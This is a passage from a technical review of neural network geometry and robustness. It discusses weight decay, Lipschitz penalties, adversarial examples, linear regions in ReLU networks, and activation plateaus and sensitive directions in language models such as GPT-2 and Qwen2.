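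Khromov and Singh ran the cleanest test of weight decay in ReLU networks. They trained ResNet20, a small residual network for CIFAR-10, for 500 epochs with eight values of weight decay from 0 to 0.0025 and changed nothing else. The steepest gradient fell as weight decay increased, with some noise, even though the network used batch normalisation, which weakens the link between weights and slope. They plot the gradient bounds but not the adversarial distances, so we can't tell from this experiment how much harder the networks were to fool. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay gave a smaller Lipschitz constant and a higher certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof that its answer stays the same within a set distance.

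Penalties on layer norms act more directly on the slope. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes Parseval networks, which push each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I so that no layer stretches its input. Other methods penalise the input gradient itself, but only at the points where training computes it. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) added a penalty on the slope of each layer and found that fooling the network then took significantly larger perturbations.

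*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) has the most informative recent comparison, between two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks of similar accuracy. One has constrained layer norms, and an attacker needs larger perturbations to fool it. The other has ordinary weight decay, and the paper lists 7,618.8 for it, apparently its Lipschitz bound. However, the constrained network was trained with Muon and the other with AdamW, and Khromov and Singh found that the choice of optimiser can change steepness dramatically. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference in robustness comes from the constraint. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, two ways of limiting layer norms gave smaller Lipschitz bounds than the baseline and stayed within one percentage point of its accuracy.

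A penalty also has little effect if its target is too loose. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises classifiers for exceeding a chosen Lipschitz constant. With targets above about 0.7, the classifiers almost never exceeded the target during training, so the penalty contributed almost nothing. With tighter targets, the penalty was still above zero at the end of training, probably because separating the classes requires some steepness.

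Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, found by search, to the training data. Szegedy and colleagues used it with weight decay to train a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and got a test error below 1.2%. Weight decay alone gave 1.6%, and carefully applied dropout about 1.3%. They do not report how far adversarial examples lay from the inputs after adversarial training.

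That distance depends on the search method. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) examined a network trained on adversarial examples from an earlier search method. Fewer images had an adversarial example within the set distance, but the examples that remained were closer on average. The paper concludes that the network had overfitted to the earlier method's examples.

None of these studies trains the same ReLU network four ways (with no penalty, weight decay, a layer-norm penalty, and adversarial training), keeps everything else fixed, and reports all three measurements. The evidence supports a modest effect of weight decay on steepness, but it is not enough to rank the four methods or to estimate how much robustness weight decay adds in a large network.

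### Random noise and searched changes

Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes found by search almost always make a network misclassify an image, while much larger random changes rarely do. On two MNIST networks with two hidden layers, searched changes of about 0.06 per pixel caused an error on every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the searched changes, caused errors on 4% to 5% of the images. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which makes the digits hard for a person to read, the networks classified about half of the images correctly.

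They proposed that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" of input space that random sampling almost never hits, and that these pockets might be as dense as the rational numbers are among the reals. If so, the output would have to fluctuate very fast around every image.

A steady slope explains the same numbers without pockets. As in the random networks, a random step in 784 dimensions changes a linear function only about 1/28 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Suppose the nearest error is 1.6 away, which is the length of a change of 0.058 per pixel found by search. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 then typically moves the output only 6% of the way towards that error, compared with 19% for noise of 0.3 and 62% for noise of 1. This matches the observed pattern of no errors at 0.1, a few at 0.3 and many at 1. The few errors at 0.3 would come from images that lie closer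 to a boundary than average.

The linear classifiers can be fooled by small changes to the input even though they have no hidden units. With the weakest weight decay, the search fooled them at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the networks with hidden layers, although their adversarial examples fill whole half-spaces rather than pockets. The two networks in the noise test used sigmoid units, so they had no kinks either. For ReLU networks of the same sizes, the 2014 paper on robust architectures lists distortions of 0.084 and 0.087. If these are also root-mean-square values, which the paper's formula leaves unclear, the ReLU networks were slightly harder to fool.

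Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on the same 30,000 images and a third on 30,000 others. Changes that always fooled the first network fooled the second on 26% of test images and the third on 6%. When they lengthened each change in the same direction, from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of size 0.1 gave error rates below 3%. The higher rates suggest that the errors don't lie in narrow pockets, because a longer step would often pass through a narrow pocket and out the other side.

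### The nearest surface and the nearest error

For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an adversarial distortion of 0.084 corresponds to a distance of about 2.4 from the image. If the range that Hanin and Rolnick measured also holds here, the nearest surface where the slope could change is between 0.002 and 0.0075 from the image, and the adversarial example is 300 to 1,200 times as far away.

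The number of surfaces between the two has to be estimated, because none of these studies counts them along a searched path. If a searched path crosses surfaces at the same rate as a path in a random direction, then about 4 to 16 of the 200 units switch for an MNIST image of typical length and a step of 2.4. In a network with 50,000 units, about 1,100 to 4,100 would switch over the same distance. A searched path may cross more, since the search uses the weights to choose its direction.

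The table of CIFAR-10 networks can be used to test whether the slope persists across these crossings. For the network of width 40, the steepest gradient at a training image was 106, and the largest output change per unit of distance over searched steps of length up to 0.5 was 87. The average slope along such a step was about 82% of the steepest local slope, and this ratio is between 79% and 83% at every width in the table. At the rate for random weights, roughly 500 to 1,000 of the width-40 network's 184,320 units would switch along a step of length 0.5, depending on how the pixels are scaled. If each switch had produced an unrelated slope, the average over 500 of them would have been about 4% of the local slope.

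The two maxima may come from different images, and a very short, very steep stretch could in principle produce the same average. But the gradients at the ends of the searches were within 6% of those at the original images, so the search did not need to reach a steeper region to raise the loss considerably and fool the network.

The failures measured in these experiments therefore come mainly from a slope that stays roughly the same across many regions and adds up over many pixels. Fast fluctuation could matter more in networks that can only just fit their data, where the slope is several times as large, or in the constructed networks of Vardi and colleagues, where a short step switches on many units that all push the output in the same direction. But even at the peak in the table, the slope persisted over the searched step as well as it did in the widest network.

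## Networks with smooth activations, and language models

Language models rarely use the ReLU. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) uses a smooth activation called GELU, and many later models use a gated one called SwiGLU. These networks have no kinks and no linear regions, so we need to define a crossing for them before asking whether thousands of crossings make their output fluctuate.

### From a kink to a band

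The GELU outputs s·Φ(s), where s is the unit's weighted sum plus bias and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below s. Like the ReLU's output, this is nearly s for large positive s and nearly 0 for large negative s, but its slope changes gradually in between.

| Weighted sum s | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of ReLU | 0 | 0 | kink | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of GELU | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

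With GELU, a unit is partly on in a band around its hyperplane, from s = −3 to s = 3. Outside the band, GELU and ReLU have almost the same slope. The band is about twice as wide for Swish, another smooth function, which outputs s/(1 + e^(−s)).

In input space, the GELU band extends 3/‖w‖ to each side of the hyperplane. Dividing w and b by ten leaves the hyperplane in place but makes the band ten times as wide. The slope of a unit a·GELU(w·x + b) can change by at most about 0.8|a|‖w‖² per unit of distance, so small weights limit how abruptly the slope changes. Small weights do not have this effect in a ReLU network, because each unit's slope changes all at once at its hyperplane.

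The effect appears in the random layer of 50,000 units used in the geometric estimates. The input is again an image of 784 random pixels, and the straight walk has length 0.28.

| Standard deviation of the weights | Typical size of s | Units inside their band | Change of gradient on the walk, ReLU | Change of gradient on the walk, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 15% | 10% | about 5.5% |
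| 0.05, the usual starting scale | 0.82 | nearly all | 10% | about 1% |

The walk crosses the same 275 hyperplanes in every case. With the larger weights, most units are clearly on or off, so the count is still roughly the number of units that switch. With the smaller weights, nearly every unit is partly on before and after the walk, so a change in the sign of s has no special importance. Training changes the size of the weighted sums, so a language model's starting weights do not determine which row it resembles after training.

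### Gates, attention and normalisation

A SwiGLU unit has two weight vectors and outputs (v·x) × Swish(w·x), where the second factor acts as a gate. Where the gate is fully open, the output is (v·x)(w·x), which is quadratic, so the slope varies even far from the gate's hyperplane. The change of slope across the hyperplane is (v·x)w. Unlike a ReLU unit's jump, this change varies along the hyperplane and is zero where v·x = 0.

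Language models have two further sources of non-linearity:

- Attention replaces the vector at one position in a text with a weighted average of vectors from several positions. With two positions, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores, so it climbs from 5% to 95% as s goes from −3 to 3. Attention alone can therefore produce flat stretches with a quick change between them.
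- Layer normalisation rescales a vector to a fixed length. A sideways step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 5 by about 11, so the same step has more effect on a shorter vector.

### What "nearby" means for text

A language model's input is a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen2 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. No token lies halfway between "very" and "in", so we must choose a space of vectors before we can define a box around a text. Researchers usually choose the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. They change this vector slightly and run the remaining layers. Most vectors they can produce this way don't correspond to any text.

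Within a ball around an activation, changes of the same size can also have very different effects on the model. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares turning an activation vector with changing its length in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For equally small displacements, turning the vector raised the error in predicting the next token by up to 42.9 times as much as changing its length. Changing the length did more harm to subject–verb agreement, however, and models with other architectures behaved differently.

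### Do dense boundaries mark changes of meaning?

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* is an early test of whether boundaries reflect meaning. "Polytope" is its term for a region with one activation pattern. For a vector in one layer, the researchers recorded which units in that layer and the later ones were on. They calculated the density of boundaries between two vectors by counting the units whose state differed and dividing by the distance between the vectors.

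In InceptionV1, the density was higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. Part of it may be a side effect of the measure. By the angle rule for random zero-bias hyperplanes, the number of differing units grows in proportion to the angle between two vectors, but the straight-line distance between vectors of equal length grows more slowly. The density is therefore 6% higher at 90 degrees than at 60 degrees, even though the hyperplanes are spread evenly. The lack of a difference in the untrained network does not rule this out, because training moves images of different classes apart.

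Two other measurements gave weaker support. On curved paths between images of different classes, the density of boundaries peaked in the middle, where the predicted class changed, but the researchers call the trend relatively weak. They also predicted that lengthening or shortening a vector would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. The density peaked about halfway to the origin, but lengthening the vector changed the class in places with few boundaries.

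For language models, the researchers treated each GELU unit in GPT-2 small as on or off, then grouped tokens by the resulting patterns. Many groups had a recognisable meaning, such as "http" with "https" in early layers and terms for groups of patients in medical trials in later ones. Similar patterns thus go with similar meanings, but this does not show that boundaries are denser between different meanings in text.

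In the online discussion of the study, one reader objected that the change in slope between the start and the end is enough to explain why lengthening a vector disrupts the network, without counting boundaries. The reader added that this explanation works for any activation function, while polytopes do not extend easily to smooth ones. The researchers replied by citing a 2018 paper by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, which replaces each on/off entry with a number between 0 and 1. They accepted the reader's account of the lengthening experiment as one of several valid ones and did not argue that counting boundaries predicts better.

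The softened code removes the sharp boundary, but its entries are not the slopes of the activation function. For GELU the natural entry is Φ(s), which is 0.84 at s = 1, while the slope there is 1.08. The study assumes that neighbouring regions compute similar functions only if no unit has unusually large weights, and it suggests measuring the difference between the regions' slope matrices, which is close to what the reader asked for. The objection is sound for the question here, because in a random ReLU network hundreds of crossings can leave the slope nearly unchanged.

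### Flat facets or a smooth function

A 2025 forum exchange discussed the same issue in relation to training. One participant argued that a network is better seen as a combinatorial object, a collection of flat facets, than as a smooth surface. Their reasons were that a ReLU network has no curvature inside a facet, and that networks with sigmoid, GELU or ReLU units end up behaving alike, so the extra smoothness seems to add nothing important. But they also said that training methods that average past gradients, such as Adam, make sense only if the surface is smooth on some scale. One possible answer was that the function is faceted for a single example but smooth on average over many.

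Others replied that the facets are so small compared with a training step that each step crosses many of them, and the optimiser in effect follows a smoothed version of the surface. One reply cited the rule that straight pieces of width h can match a smooth curve with an error proportional to h². Another participant doubted that small facets are enough, because neighbouring ones might point in unrelated directions.

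Much of the exchange concerned the training error as a function of the weights, which can curve even where the output is linear in the input. But the doubt also applies to inputs. The h² rule guarantees that fine enough pieces can follow a gentle curve, as in the approximate parabola with 2,047 kinks, but not that a given network's pieces do. In Balduzzi and colleagues' untrained 24-layer networks, the slopes at neighbouring grid points were unrelated. Whether the smooth view is right therefore depends on how much the slope changes between neighbouring facets and on the size of the step.

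### Plateaus and edges in language models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured how GPT-2 small's output changes around an activation, using texts of ten tokens. They took the residual-stream vector after the first layer at the last token, rotated it in a random direction without changing its length, and compared the model's next-token predictions. Around vectors from real texts, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached 40 degrees. Around random vectors with the same mean and covariance, they began to change immediately. When the vectors were perturbed just before the last layer instead, the difference between real and random vectors disappeared, so the layers in between must produce the flatness.

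Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in 50 steps along a straight line from one prompt's vector to another's in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how far the vector after the last layer had moved from its starting point, as a fraction of its distance at the end of the line. If the output changed steadily, this fraction would rise with slope 1.

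For two sentences about a house that were identical except for the last word, "very" or "in", the curve stayed flat, jumped, and then stayed flat again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was nearly straight. Among random pairs of prompts in the smallest Qwen2 model, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 ended in the same token, and pairs with a steepest slope above 10 ended in different tokens. At a slope of 10, the output would complete its whole change in a tenth of the path.

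Some of this steepness arises because the vector is shorter partway along the straight path. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, the direction turns about 27% faster at the midpoint than on average, which is much too little to explain a slope of 10.

Untrained models had nearly straight curves. The jump sharpened during training and was sharper in larger models, as measured on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts. This gives the argument's conclusion some support, because trained language models do have places where the output changes fast, but the path typically crossed only one.

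Hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign along the same kind of path. Janiak and colleagues conclude that a stable region contains many polytopes. The count is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it covers only the 4,864 gates of the last layer and compares only the two ends of the path. Since the model gives different outputs at the two ends, many of those gates should differ, and most of them could have switched at the edge of the stable region. The count shows that thousands of gates can switch along a path where the output visibly changes once, but not how many switch within a flat stretch.

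Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, measured where GELU units switch on or off as they rotated from one prompt's vector to another's in GPT-2 Large, counting a unit as on when its output was above zero. In each layer, the density of switches rose moderately at the edge of a plateau and the size of the slope matrix spiked in the same place, so boundary counts and slope measurements agree in direction near an edge. The count is flawed, though, because a GELU unit that moves from s = −0.1 to s = 0.1 registers as a switch even though its slope changes by only 0.16.

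They also tested where the flatness comes from. Holding the output of the attention blocks constant along the path barely affected the curves, but doing the same for the feed-forward blocks, which contain the GELU units, removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original, although it had first been trained with normalisation.

The plateaus became flatter and the edges sharper with each layer. This can happen without any single layer being steep, because the stretching multiplies across layers, as in the sawtooth. If each of the 35 layers after the first stretched differences at the midpoint by 10%, the total stretch would be about 28-fold.

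### Which directions leave the plateau

Moving in a random direction tests only typical small changes, and a chosen direction could reach an edge much sooner. Heimersheim and Mendel found that moving towards another real activation changed GPT-2's output earlier than moving in a random direction. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in this result, because his work with Lee for *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (2024) suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

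Newer experiments use directions that represent a concept. *Finding features in transformers* (2026), a preliminary report on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, computes such directions as the average difference between activations on matched prompts, for instance in English and Mandarin. Activations left the plateau at much smaller angles when rotated along this difference than when rotated along differences between random texts. In the Qwen model, a rotation of about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. Activations stay on a plateau in most directions, but a well-chosen change of moderate size can still greatly alter the output.

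*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests whether the models handle concept directions differently from other directions or merely respond more strongly to them. The researchers rotated activations along two concept directions and along mixtures of both, and recorded the angle at which the output left the plateau. After rescaling each direction by its own angle, they fitted the curve |x|^p + |y|^p = 1. When p = 2 the curve is a circle, so a mixture leaves the plateau at the same rescaled angle as a pure direction. The mean exponent was 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 to 2.05 for the controls.

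An exponent of 2.42 means an even mixture has to go about 6% farther than a pure direction. If the thresholds were completely independent, it would have to go 41% farther. The effect appeared in six model families but was small. The researchers interpret it as error correction, in which a model suppresses small disturbances spread over many concepts while staying responsive to a change in one.

A comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report gives a simpler reason for the plateaus. Real texts with the same continuation produce slightly different activations, so a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for all of them. Heimersheim replied that this explains why plateaus are useful but not how the layers produce them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found no plateaus around artificial activations built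 from directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a few active components. Flatness around real activations therefore doesn't guarantee flatness elsewhere in the space, where an edge may lie much closer.
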